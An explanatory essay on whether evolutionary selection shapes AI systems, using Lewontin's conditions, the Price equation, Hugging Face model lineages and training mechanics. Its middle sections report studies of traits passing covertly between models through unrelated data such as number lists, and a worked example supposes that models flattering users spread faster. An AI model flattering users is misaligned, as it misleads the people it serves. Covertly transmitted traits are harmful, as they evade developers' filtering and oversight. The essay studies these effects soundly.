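# Whether selection pressures still shape AI systems that human engineers design

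## What is selection, and how does it differ from design?

Engineers design artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI chooses the data, software and training method for a model, the large file of numbers that a chatbot or coding assistant runs on, and tests the model before selling access to it. After that, the company mostly doesn't control how the model fares. Customers adopt it or drop it, outside developers build on it or ignore it, regulators may restrict it, and a newer model usually replaces it within a year or so. Some models have many descendants and others have none, a pattern that nobody designed even though each model had a designer.

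In biology, selection is the process by which some variants last longer or leave more copies than others because of their traits. It can happen without a planner, as it does in the wild, but it can also happen among things that people plan. Whether it happens among AI systems, and how strongly, depends first on how selection is defined.

### The three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Charles Darwin's theory to three principles:

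1. Individuals in a population differ in form and behaviour.
2. Individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much each contributes to later generations.

As long as these conditions hold, the population will change. A variant's fitness is the amount it contributes to the next generation. The term doesn't imply that the variant is good or desirable, so a weed that takes over a garden is fitter than the roses.

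Lewontin pointed out how little the list requires. It does not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he wrote that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents through genes or through culture. It does not specify why some variants do better. Nor does it require scarcity. If two strains of bacteria have surplus food and one divides faster, they are already undergoing selection, because the faster strain makes up a growing share of the total. The list also does not specify where the variants come from, so a population could satisfy it even if engineers designed every member.

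One of his examples involves bare molecules in a setting that people had arranged. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues put RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a test tube with its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced new types, one of which resisted an inhibitor, a substance that slows the copying. Without the inhibitor, both the resistant type and the original doubled every minute. With it, the resistant type doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1. At those rates, the resistant type multiplies about a thousandfold in twenty minutes and the original about thirtyfold. The inhibitor is a selection pressure, meaning a feature of the surroundings that helps the bearers of one trait to last or multiply more than the bearers of another. The molecules evolved under this pressure even though the experimenters had chosen it.

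Philosophers have since revised the wording. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, notes that the 1970 version is too strict because it requires fitness itself to be heritable. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller, even if height brings no advantage from then on. Lewontin's later version requires only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait. The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes that version, in which he calls the three conditions necessary as well as sufficient. Godfrey-Smith also interprets resemblance loosely, requiring only that offspring be more like their parents than like individuals picked at random from the parents' generation.

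His other repair concerns the time reproduction takes. If one type of cell splits in two every day and another every two days, every cell has two offspring, so counting offspring per parent shows no difference in fitness. Yet after ten days, one cell of the first type has become 1,024 and one of the second has become 32. This matters for AI because developers replace their models at different speeds. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a mathematical study of mixed populations, puts one AI generation, a cycle of training and deployment, at roughly three months to a year. The fastest cycle is therefore about four times as fast as the slowest, and 25 to 120 AI generations pass for each human one.

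None of these versions rules out a designer. Godfrey-Smith goes further and denies that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has any theoretical importance within biology. He observes that many cases people call natural depend on preference and choice, as when a peahen chooses among peacocks.

### Breeding with and without a plan

In *Selection by Man*, a chapter from 1868, Darwin distinguished methodical, unconscious and natural selection. The first two differ only in what the breeder intends.

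Methodical selection means breeding towards a standard set in advance. Darwin's *The Origin of Species* (1859) describes how merino breeders in Saxony laid each sheep on a table and studied it as a connoisseur studies a picture. They did this three times, months apart, marking and grading the sheep each time, and bred only from the very best.

In unconscious selection, people keep the animals they value and discard the rest without intending to change the breed, but it changes anyway. Darwin's best example is two English sheep owners, Mr Buckley and Mr Burgess, who bred purely from the breeder Robert Bakewell's stock for more than fifty years. Neither wanted a new kind of sheep, yet their flocks came to differ so much that they looked like separate varieties. According to Darwin, pears improved in the same way. Gardeners in classical times grew the best pear they could get, sowed its seeds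 and picked out any slightly better tree that came up, without thinking about the fruit people would eat many centuries later.

Natural selection does not require anyone to prefer some organisms over others. Darwin held that it also acts on domestic animals and crops, independently of their owners and sometimes against the owners' wishes. If a farmer sows several varieties of wheat together and harvests the seed without separating it, the hardier and more productive kinds gradually replace the others, even though the farmer never chose them.

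Darwin admitted that no sharp line separates methodical selection from unconscious selection, since anyone who keeps a fine animal will probably hope for young like it. He thought unconscious selection was more important for his argument because it showed that many small, uncoordinated choices can produce large, lasting change. A software market works in much the same way. Someone who switches chatbot subscriptions wants help with their work this month and isn't thinking about what chatbots should be like in ten years.

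### Machines, and variation with a purpose

Within four years of the publication of Darwin's book, the English writer Samuel Butler had extended its ideas from animals to machines. Butler, who was living in New Zealand, had received a copy in 1860 or 1861 (Jones, 1912). On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pen name Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life with its own lines of descent, in which the watch had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might yet drive clocks to extinction. He wrote that usefulness to people had played the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. He also recognized that machines, unlike animals and plants, could not reproduce without people. He expected this to last until they acquired reproductive organs of a kind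 hardly conceivable in his day, which he thought might eventually happen because it was in people's interest to build them.

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, proposed that engineers build a simple "child machine" and teach it, instead of programming an adult mind (Turing, 1950). The first attempt would surely fail, so they would have to try one machine, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. The selector was therefore the machine's builder, rather than its users as in Butler's account. Both builders and users select AI systems today, and they need not agree.

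Turing expected his process to be much quicker than evolution, partly because the experimenter need not wait for random mutations. Someone who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a change that will fix it. Almost all variation in AI is directed, meaning that people create new variants on purpose to have some property, rather than making random changes to a program and seeing which copies sell.

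If designers could foresee everything, they would build only the version that was going to succeed, and selection would have no variants to act on. Godfrey-Smith notes that a few summaries of evolution are stricter and require variation to be random, citing as an example a 1999 article that Lewontin co-wrote. Godfrey-Smith leaves this requirement out. He argues that selection can act on variants that somebody aimed in a useful direction, though it may then explain less of the result than it would if the variants were random.

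In a hypothetical case, ten companies each set out to build a better coding assistant, and all ten succeed. Customers keep three, which happen to be the fastest. Design explains why the survivors write good code, since all ten do, while selection explains why they are fast, since some of the ten were slow. A formula called the Price equation makes this kind of split exact. The companies' foresight improved all ten products, but it did not extend to which ones customers would keep, since the seven that lost presumably expected to succeed.

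Foresight changes the supply of variants a good deal. The forum post *Machine Evolution* lists several ways technology differs from biology in this respect. A gene that disappears from a population is gone unless mutation recreates it, while an engineer can retrieve an abandoned idea from an old file. Many people can work on one problem and compare designs before anyone builds anything, whereas evolution has to build every variant to test it, and most mutations do harm. The post concludes that machines can change far faster and with less waste, but that the new forms still face selection once they exist.

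Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, turn this into a mathematical model. In each generation every individual takes one of two actions, *a* or *b*. With probability *p* the environment rewards *a*, and otherwise it rewards *b*. Individuals that chose the rewarded action have *m* offspring each, and the others have none. If a line of descendants takes action *a* a fraction *f* of the time, its average growth rate, measured in logarithms, is

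log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

The rate is highest when *f* equals *p*, that is, when the line spreads its bets in proportion to the odds. Any other *f* costs it

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

in growth per generation. Take an environment that rewards *a* 70 percent of the time and a line that splits its choices evenly. The cost comes to about 0.08, which sounds small, but in a typical run the line shrinks to a tenth of the size of a perfectly matched rival in about 28 generations.

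Lo and Zhao then change the environment and compare three ways a population can adapt. Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour is fixed at birth, and the population adapts only as better-suited lineages outgrow the rest, which can take arbitrarily long if those lineages start out rare. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and their offspring inherit the improvement. Under agent-directed evolution, each individual also generates several altered versions of itself, evaluates them and keeps the best. When learning works well enough, the agent-directed population adapts fastest and the Darwinian one slowest. Generating more versions always helps, but even in the most favourable case the gain grows with the logarithm of their number, so going from ten versions to a hundred only doubles it.

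In the next step of the model, Lo and Zhao let individuals evaluate their altered versions against a wrong target. The population then improves quickly by its own measure but grows more slowly than it could, and generating more versions only brings it to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection continues because offspring still depend on what the environment rewards, and it can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly. The model has only two actions, so it cannot give rates for real AI development, but it does show that directed search and selection can run at the same time and favour different behaviours.

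### From training to retirement

A large AI model goes through several rounds of sorting between its first training run and its withdrawal, with different people doing each round.

A model starts training with random numbers, called weights. It predicts each next word in passages from an enormous collection of text, and after every batch a procedure called gradient descent shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Within a run there is only one model, which changes step by step. Outside the run, the developer's researchers select among training recipes. They train many small models on different mixtures of data and with different settings, compare the scores, and use the best recipe for the full-size model.

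The developer then shapes the model's behaviour with examples, ratings and rewards, a stage called post-training. Typically the model produces several answers to the same request, human raters or scoring programs mark some as better, and further training makes similar answers more likely. The variants here are single answers. The people who sort them include raters who may never have met the engineers and the people who wrote the scoring programs.

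By the end, the developer usually has several candidate versions. Staff test them for ability and safety, release one and shelve the others. This is the stage most like the Saxon breeders' practice of examining sheep on a table, since both involve repeated inspections against a standard set beforehand.

More people take part in selection when a model is ready for release. Managers decide whether to release it and at what price, a government may forbid or delay it, and cloud companies and app makers decide whether to offer it to their own customers. Once it is in use, individuals and businesses choose between it and its competitors every day through what they open, pay for and cancel. A model that more of them choose runs in more copies. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* treats each running copy as the individual that selection acts on, and describes copies as earning revenue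 and attention that can fund further copies. In that study, the environment consists of markets, the supply of energy and hardware, the law and the human population.

If the model's maker has published the weights, other developers may then copy and alter it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced this on Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing models, which held 1.86 million of them at the time. One family in their data descends from Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM that had 18 direct offspring. Five were fine-tunes, versions trained further for a particular purpose, and the rest were quantizations, which store the weights less precisely so that the model fits on smaller machines. Only two, both fine-tunes, had offspring of their own, and one had far more than the other. The whole family came to 147 models over five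 generations. Scattered programmers did the selecting here, each by choosing a model as the starting point for a project.

The same data show directed variation. If changes between parent and offspring were small and random, a model should resemble its parent more than it resembles its siblings, the other models fine-tuned from that parent. Laufer and colleagues found that siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, so different programmers must often have been making the same changes. The comparison used each model's public description, such as its licence, languages and intended task, and not its weights.

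Finally, the developer retires the model, usually because a newer one does the same work better or more cheaply and the old one occupies costly processors. Godfrey-Smith discusses a close parallel called culling, in which individuals of one type die off faster than those of another and none reproduce, so the mix of types changes because of their traits. He is inclined to say that culling is part of evolution by natural selection but does not amount to it on its own. Retirement is therefore selection in the sense of sorting, and it counts as evolution only if the models kept in use pass something on to their successors.

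### Which pressures count

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines selection pressures as forces that shape how systems evolve by influencing how they adapt to the demands of their environment. It describes gradient descent as the most salient of these pressures in building today's most powerful systems. Selection also happens when developers and users discard and replace models based on how they perform after release, which the paper says could become more relevant in future.

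That ranking is hard to reconcile with a comparison they make just before it, which likens gradient descent on a single model to the growth of one organism from embryo to adult. They compare evolution only to the choices that developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, ban or copy. The two statements are consistent only if "selection pressure" covers anything that pushes behaviour in some direction, whether or not there are rival variants to sort. Lewontin's conditions support the comparison over the ranking, because a market full of models is a population, or close to one, while one model whose weights change is not. Gradient descent may still shape behaviour more strongly than any customer does, but it does so by changing one model rather than by sorting variants.

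Hammond and colleagues add two points that hold on either reading. First, any pressure on AI systems can take effect quickly, because they escape the limits that slow biological adaptation. Developers can rewrite their parts almost at will, and the systems can pass large amounts of information to one another. Second, selection pressure differs from competitive pressure, which can exist where nothing is able to adapt. For example, two firms may compete fiercely on price for years while selling the same product, which neither can change.

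People, or procedures that people set up, do the sorting at every stage from the first recipe to retirement. An essay on the website Human Progress finds this reassuring. It grants that natural selection can work in any medium, including computers, but argues that AI systems are domesticated, much like dogs, because humans still decide which ones to develop and release. The argument is strongest for internal testing, where a few people apply a written standard. It is weaker for the millions of users and programmers who come later, each choosing for their own reasons. Even complete control over selection doesn't make its long-term results predictable. Buckley and Burgess decided which of their sheep bred, but neither could have said what the flock would look like in fifty years.

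## What do AI systems inherit, and how much of their change is selection?

Buckley and Burgess could change their flocks just by choosing which sheep to breed from, because lambs resemble their parents. A new AI model, however, takes different things from several predecessors, and Lewontin's condition that offspring resemble their parents holds much better for some of these things than for others.

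### What passes from one model to the next

A model inherits the most when a developer makes it by fine-tuning somebody else's published model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, trains a small add-on instead of adjusting the parent's weights. With or without LoRA, the new model starts with all of the parent's abilities and tendencies, including any that nobody has noticed. Developers can also merge two models, so that the result has two parents. Laufer and colleagues liken this to sexual reproduction, and found it considerably rarer on Hugging Face than other ways of deriving a model.

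When a company trains a new flagship model from scratch, it starts with random weights, so the model inherits no weights from earlier ones. But engineers reuse the architecture (the layout of the network), the training code, the collections of text and the scoring programs that mark answers as good or bad. They may also reuse the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that precedes each conversation. Most of these are files that engineers can copy exactly, edit line by line or take from a competitor who has published them, so a model may get its architecture from one company and much of its data from another.

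Models also learn from text that earlier models wrote. Some of this text is mixed in with other text from the web. Developers also use model-written text deliberately in distillation, where they train one model, the student, to imitate the output of another, the teacher.

Text can carry habits that nobody meant to pass on. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175 percent after OpenAI released GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the rise to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which rewarded answers that mentioned such creatures. Nerdy produced only 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". The habit then spread to other personalities. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a rewarded quirk, especially when developers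 reuse a model's answers as training data. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, although it never had the Nerdy personality.

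### Traits that pass through unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning*, a 2025 paper by Alex Cloud and colleagues, describes a kind of inheritance that is much harder to filter than mentions of goblins, which are easy to find and delete. *Nature* published a later version in 2026. The researchers told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers, and the student came to prefer owls too. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning.

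Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In the teacher's instructions, they told it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then asked it to continue a list of three-digit numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything except such numbers and the marks between them. The student trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers without ever receiving the instruction about cats. Finally, they asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

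The original result held only when teacher and student shared a base model. Transfer failed between models that had started from different random weights. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for this. When two models start with the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output on any subject tends to move its weights in the direction the other's have already moved.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found a more specific mechanism. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and training the student on the teacher's numbers produces nearly the same shift in the student. Cancelling the shift while the teacher wrote the numbers removed almost all of the effect. Different models represent the same concept along different directions, so a shift that means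 "cat" in one may mean nothing in another. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers a related explanation, that two networks must start out very similar to end up with the same links between biases and patterns of numbers.

The newest test suggests that subliminal inheritance does not strictly require shared weights, so it can pass between lineages, which genes rarely do. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compared small models that differed in their starting weights, the order or source of their training data, their size or their architecture. Some preference passed in every condition, though much less than when teacher and student came from the same model. In 97 percent of same-model runs, the student gave the preferred animal a higher probability than any student in the control group did. Among those runs, the median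 gain was 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, only 19 percent of runs met that threshold, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

Shared ancestry mattered less under another form of distillation, in which the student writes ordinary text and trains on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. The text never mentioned bears, but the transfer was not wholly subliminal, because the teacher's probabilities covered every word in its vocabulary, including animal names. In a version of the experiment that left those names out, transfer fell sharply. Developers increasingly use this method in post-training, so it may matter more in practice than training on number lists does.

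Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues regard it as a fragile by-product of LoRA. In one of their experiments, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9 percent to 50.4 percent, but only when they tested the student with the system prompt used in its training. With an empty prompt, the share was 12.9 percent. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a LoRA add-on. Tang and colleagues did obtain transfer while training all the weights, so LoRA isn't essential, although their model was far smaller. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) raises a different doubt.

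In studies of preferences, the teacher favours a particular animal, so, according to that paper, nobody can tell whether the student acquires the preference or only becomes more likely to mention the animal.

Developers who filter the training text can't be sure they have removed a trait, and a model may resemble the models it derives from in ways that nobody has measured.

### Splitting the change in two

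Even where inheritance is strong, a population can change because some variants leave more descendants than others or because descendants differ from their parents. In the early 1970s, George Price found a formula that separates these two effects. The derivation here follows *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020).

Take a population of parents and number them. Parent *i* makes up a share *qᵢ* of the population and has a score *zᵢ* for some trait. Its descendants make up a share *qᵢ′* of the next generation. Its fitness is the ratio of the two,

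*wᵢ* = *qᵢ′* / *qᵢ*,

so a parent whose line keeps its share has a fitness of 1, and the average fitness is always 1. The descendants' score is *zᵢ* + Δ*zᵢ*, where Δ*zᵢ* is whatever changed between parent and offspring. The average score before and after is then

before: Σ *qᵢzᵢ*

after: Σ *qᵢwᵢ*(*zᵢ* + Δ*zᵢ*).

Subtracting one from the other gives

change = (Σ *qᵢwᵢzᵢ* − Σ *qᵢzᵢ*) + Σ *qᵢwᵢ*Δ*zᵢ*.

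The part in brackets is the average of fitness times score, minus the average fitness times the average score (the average fitness is 1, so it drops out of sight). Statisticians call this quantity a covariance. It is positive when high scorers tend to have high fitness and negative when they tend to have low fitness. The Price equation is therefore

change in average = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*),

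where E stands for an average over the parents. The covariance is the selection term. The other part is the transmission term, the average difference between offspring and parents, with more weight on parents that left more descendants. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives the same equation before turning to AI systems that design their successors.

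Suppose that three equally common families of models differ in how much they flatter their users, and that the more flattering ones spread faster.

| Family | Share before | Flattery score | Fitness | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 2 | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| B | 1/3 | 4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| C | 1/3 | 6 | 1.5 | 1/2 |

The average score starts at 4. If offspring are exactly like their parents, the new average is 2 × 1/6 + 4 × 1/3 + 6 × 1/2, or 4.67, so selection has raised the average by 0.67.

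If engineers cut flattery by 1 point in every family, the transmission term is −1 and the average falls to 3.67. If they cut it by only 0.3, the average rises to 4.37. In that case, every company's new model flatters less than its old one, but users as a whole encounter more flattery than before. A cut of 0.67 points per generation would keep the average unchanged.

The effect of a cut also depends on which family it targets. Taking 2 points off family C alone lowers the average by 1 point, because C's descendants make up half of the new population. Taking 2 points off family A, which already flatters very little, lowers it by only 0.33.

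The strength of selection also depends on how much the scores vary. The covariance equals the variance of the scores multiplied by the slope of the best-fit straight line relating fitness to score. In the example, the variance is 2.67 and the slope is 0.25. If the families had scored 3, 4 and 5 and the market had rewarded each point of flattery just as much, selection would have added only 0.17. If they had all scored 4, it would have added nothing, even if users strongly preferred flattery.

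### What the split does not explain

The Price equation is true by definition for any population. It can't be used to forecast evolution, since fitness and inheritance may be different in the next generation. Critics have compared it to a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is exactly what someone learning the game needs to know, and that the equation is useful because it defines selection.

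The Price equation does not show what caused a change. Suppose a firm sells a single model, users complain that it flatters them, and the firm retrains it, lowering its flattery score from 6 to 4. With one parent and one offspring, there is no variation for selection to act on, so the covariance is zero. The whole 2-point drop counts as transmission, even though users' complaints caused it.

Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, explains that a split of this kind only describes a change. To call one part a cause, somebody has to choose a comparison by saying what would have differed and what would have stayed the same. For the single firm, the natural comparison is with a market in which nobody complained, which the equation doesn't include.

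The answer also depends on what counts as the population. The firm might have trained ten candidate replacements and released the one that flattered users least. That choice counts as selection among the candidates but as transmission among released models. So it makes little sense to ask what share of AI's change is due to selection without saying which variants are competing and over what period.

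Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that the Price equation requires countable links that run one way, from ancestor to descendant. Two people who revise a theory by sending drafts back and forth are both ancestors and both descendants, so neither has a definite fitness. Nettle also quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that with too many parents there are no parents at all. Fine-tuned models usually meet the requirement because each starts from one identifiable set of weights, but a model trained on web pages that contain the output of dozens of other models does not.

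### Drift on Hugging Face

Laufer and colleagues have the largest dataset on AI family trees, with some lines reaching nearly 40 generations. Besides comparing siblings, they used the models' public descriptions to trace what changed between parent and child. For each pair of traits, such as two licences, they recorded which direction of change was more common. They then searched for the ordering of all the traits that matched as many of these directions as possible. If changes went equally often both ways, no ordering could account for much more than half of the changes.

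The child model's licence differed from its parent's in 15 percent of about 320,000 parent–child pairs, and 84 percent of those changes ran in the same direction along a single ordering of licences. Models tended to move from restrictive licences, such as those written for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, towards permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 and MIT, or towards "copyleft" licences, which require derived works to stay open. The changes often removed bans on commercial use. Some may well have broken the parent's terms. Gemma's licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include the original agreement.

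The models at the head of large families tend to be listed with many languages, and their descendants with one or a few, usually including English. There was no comparable drift towards Chinese, even though Chinese developers were publishing more and more models.

A parent model's model card, the page that explains what a model is for and how its makers built it, was about twice as long as that of a model derived from it, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30 percent of derived models had a card containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

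The declared task changed in 23 percent of pairs, and 95 percent of those changes followed one order, from basic operations such as filling in missing words, through translation and text generation, to classification and reinforcement learning. Laufer and colleagues hypothesize that this order mirrors the stages of building an AI system.

All four trends are differences between parents and children, so they belong to the transmission term. Laufer and colleagues attribute them to outside pressures, including demand for English-language products and a culture of openness among programmers. That may be right, but such pressures, like the pressure on the firm with one model, would change what developers make without necessarily changing whose models get copied. Some of the drift may have simpler causes. Fine-tuning software often writes the model card itself, which would shorten documentation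 even if nobody preferred it short. Uploaders also fill in the descriptions themselves, so a language may be missing only because the uploader didn't list it.

The selection term depends on whether models with permissive licences or short cards leave more descendants than other models. The study does not report this, though the dataset records both traits and offspring. The two terms could have opposite effects. Every parent in the comparison is a model that somebody chose to build on, so if thorough documentation encourages that choice, selection favours long cards while each round of fine-tuning shortens them.

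Nettle simulated this kind of conflict using songs. Each simulation followed 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with every new singer learning from five in the generation before. In the first version, singers with simple songs attracted more pupils. In the second, pupils chose their teachers at random but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable. In the third, pupils sought out singers with complicated songs but forgot so much that the songs still became simpler. The three graphs of average complexity look almost identical, although selection favoured simplicity in the first version, had no effect in the second and opposed simplicity in the third.

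In genetics, a steady trend is usually good evidence of selection, because DNA copying has no general tendency to improve the organism. But people who copy songs or software change them in consistent directions, so even a smooth trend in AI models is not enough to show that selection produced it.

### Do AI architectures evolve like organisms?

Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, looked for patterns in AI that biologists already know from living things. Spiro collected 935 ablations from 161 publications. An ablation is an experiment in which researchers remove or alter one part of a network and measure how the network's performance changes. Spiro treated each removal or alteration as a mutation and the change in performance as its effect on fitness.

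Researchers removed a component entirely in 568 cases. The removal made the network worse in 68 percent of them, made little difference in 19 percent and made it better in 13 percent. The distribution of effects is lopsided, with a long tail of severe damage, much like the distributions for mutations in yeast, fruit flies and viruses. The main difference is that beneficial changes are more common in AI. Spiro puts their share at 1 to 6 percent in the organisms compared and attributes the higher figure in AI to engineers' foresight.

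He also listed 125 named architectures that appeared between 2012 and 2024. Their number followed an S-shaped curve that levels off at about 142, with bursts of new designs in 2017 and 2021 that he compares to the spread of mammals after the dinosaurs died out. Fourteen features, including the attention mechanism that modern language models rely on, each arose independently three to five times, much as eyes evolved independently in different animals.

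The evidence is weaker than the match suggests. Spiro acknowledges that he had no measurements of individual mutations for most of the organisms and generated artificial samples from published summaries. A language model extracted 795 of the 935 AI entries. The 140 that he collected by hand included no beneficial changes, so every beneficial change behind the 13 percent came from the model's extractions. Spiro thinks the hand-collected set was the biased one, which is possible. In any case, it is doubtful that the 13 percent measures researchers' foresight, as he claims. Researchers usually remove a component to show that the network needs it, so an improvement means that including the component was a mistake.

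Spiro concedes that the lopsided curve alone could reflect only modular construction. Removing random parts from a Boeing 737 would probably also do harm more often than good, and occasionally great harm. Tests that deliberately damage software do produce such a curve. His case depends on the curve, the bursts and the repeated inventions occurring together. But the repeated inventions are uncertain too, because AI researchers read one another's papers across fields, and he accepts that his counts are upper limits.

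A more basic problem is that the study uses "fitness" to mean a test score, while in the Price equation it means the number of descendants. An architecture can score well and never be used again. The study doesn't measure whether better-scoring designs left more successors, so it has no selection term.

Spiro argues that such patterns come from the layout of possible designs, with its few good solutions and many bad ones, rather than from the way anyone searches among them. If so, blind mutation and careful engineering would leave much the same patterns, and we could not use them to tell selection from design.

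Separating them requires measuring both terms. Nettle describes two music experiments that each isolated one term. In one, members of the public chose among computer-generated tunes but could not alter them. In the other, people passed material along a chain, altering it as they went, with no choice about what to copy. Both produced steady change towards features common in human music, so either process can produce such change alone. *Network traits driving knowledge evolution in open collaboration systems* (2023) applies the Price equation to things people build together online, comparing the strength of selection under different ways of dividing up the population.

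Hugging Face keeps enough records for someone to do the same with published models. It is harder to do with commercial models because companies seldom disclose which earlier models' weights, data or answers they used to make a new one.

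## Is training a neural network a kind of evolution?

In the Price equation, any change between a parent model and its offspring counts as transmission. When a company trains a flagship model from scratch, much of that change happens during the training run, where a long series of small adjustments turns random weights into a working system. Some researchers describe this as selection too. Whether they are right matters because a well-known argument that advanced AI will be dangerous starts from what evolution did to human beings.

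### How gradient descent works

Gradient descent needs a loss function, a formula that turns a network's mistakes into a single number, with lower numbers being better. For a model that predicts the next word, the usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the model gave that word a 50 percent chance and 4.6 if it gave it a 1 percent chance.

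Each step of training then goes as follows:

1. The network makes predictions for a batch of examples, and the loss function scores them.
2. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards through the network and calculates a slope for every weight, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly.
3. The training program moves every weight a little way against its slope, using the rule

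new weight = old weight − *η* × slope,

where *η*, the learning rate, is a small number that the engineers choose.

A network with only one weight might multiply its input by that weight. To turn 2 into 6, it needs a weight of 3. It starts with a weight of 1 and produces 2, which is 4 too low. If the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 16 and its slope with respect to the weight is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8, the output becomes 3.6 and the loss falls to 5.76. The next step takes the weight to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. The steps get smaller as the weight approaches 3 because the loss curve flattens there.

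### How it differs from natural selection

Mutations occur without regard to what would help, so natural selection has no gradient to follow, and a mutation affects the number of descendants only after an organism has lived with it. This would hardly matter for the one-weight network, since half of all random nudges go the right way. In a network with a billion weights, though, nearly every random direction is almost at right angles to the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A small random step typically changes the loss by about 1/31,600 as much as a gradient step of the same length (31,600 is roughly the square root of a billion), and half the time it raises the loss.

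Gradient descent also works on one model at a time, so the Price equation's selection term is zero, as it was for the firm with a single model. Yet Frank (2025) shows in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* that selection and gradient descent are closely related mathematically. Selection changes a population's average trait by the variance times the slope of fitness against the trait. In gradient descent, the learning rate takes the place of the variance and is multiplied by the slope of the loss, with the sign reversed because lower loss is better. Frank derives one from the other by narrowing a population until its members are nearly identical, so that the slope fitted across them becomes the ordinary slope at a single point.

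Many training methods lie between these extremes. Adam, a widely used one, keeps a running record of recent slopes. Frank interprets this record as a substitute for a population, with the same network at successive moments standing in for many networks at once. He also says that his law is a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. So the shared formula doesn't show that training involves competing variants. Selection and training also differ in practice, because a breeder can't make a herd taller if every animal carries the same genes for height, whereas gradient descent can change any weight whose slope isn't zero.

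A population might still exist inside the network. Researchers who study how networks work often divide them into circuits, groups of weights that do one job together, and one could think of these as competing for influence. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) started from this idea of "circuit Darwinism" but came to doubt it, because its predictions depend heavily on how one defines a circuit and its environment, and the obvious definitions don't seem consistent.

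Training also differs from natural selection in having a target. An engineer writes the loss function before training begins, whereas biologists work out fitness afterwards by counting the descendants that organisms leave. In this respect, training is more like the Saxon breeders' inspections than like life in the wild.

Evolution and training also store different things. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit in 750 megabytes. That is too little to record what a person knows, since an adult brain has something like a hundred trillion connections. Genes instead set up a brain that learns, and most of what it learns is lost when the person dies unless somebody has passed it on. A neural network's weights hold what it has learned, and engineers can copy them exactly.

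Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that relies on rewards, comes closer to evolution because it sorts the model's alternative answers to each problem by score, and the scores don't indicate how to improve an answer. Training can't reward a trick the model never tries, just as a variant that never appears can't spread through a population. But the answers don't reproduce. Training uses them and their scores to adjust the single set of weights that produces the next batch.

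### Learning within a lifetime

These differences have persuaded several writers that training is more like the learning an animal does during its life. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed such a comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system as versatile as a person. In his analogy, the human genome corresponds to the code for training and running a model, learning over a lifetime corresponds to training, and the way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained model. The engineers who wrote the code correspond to evolution.

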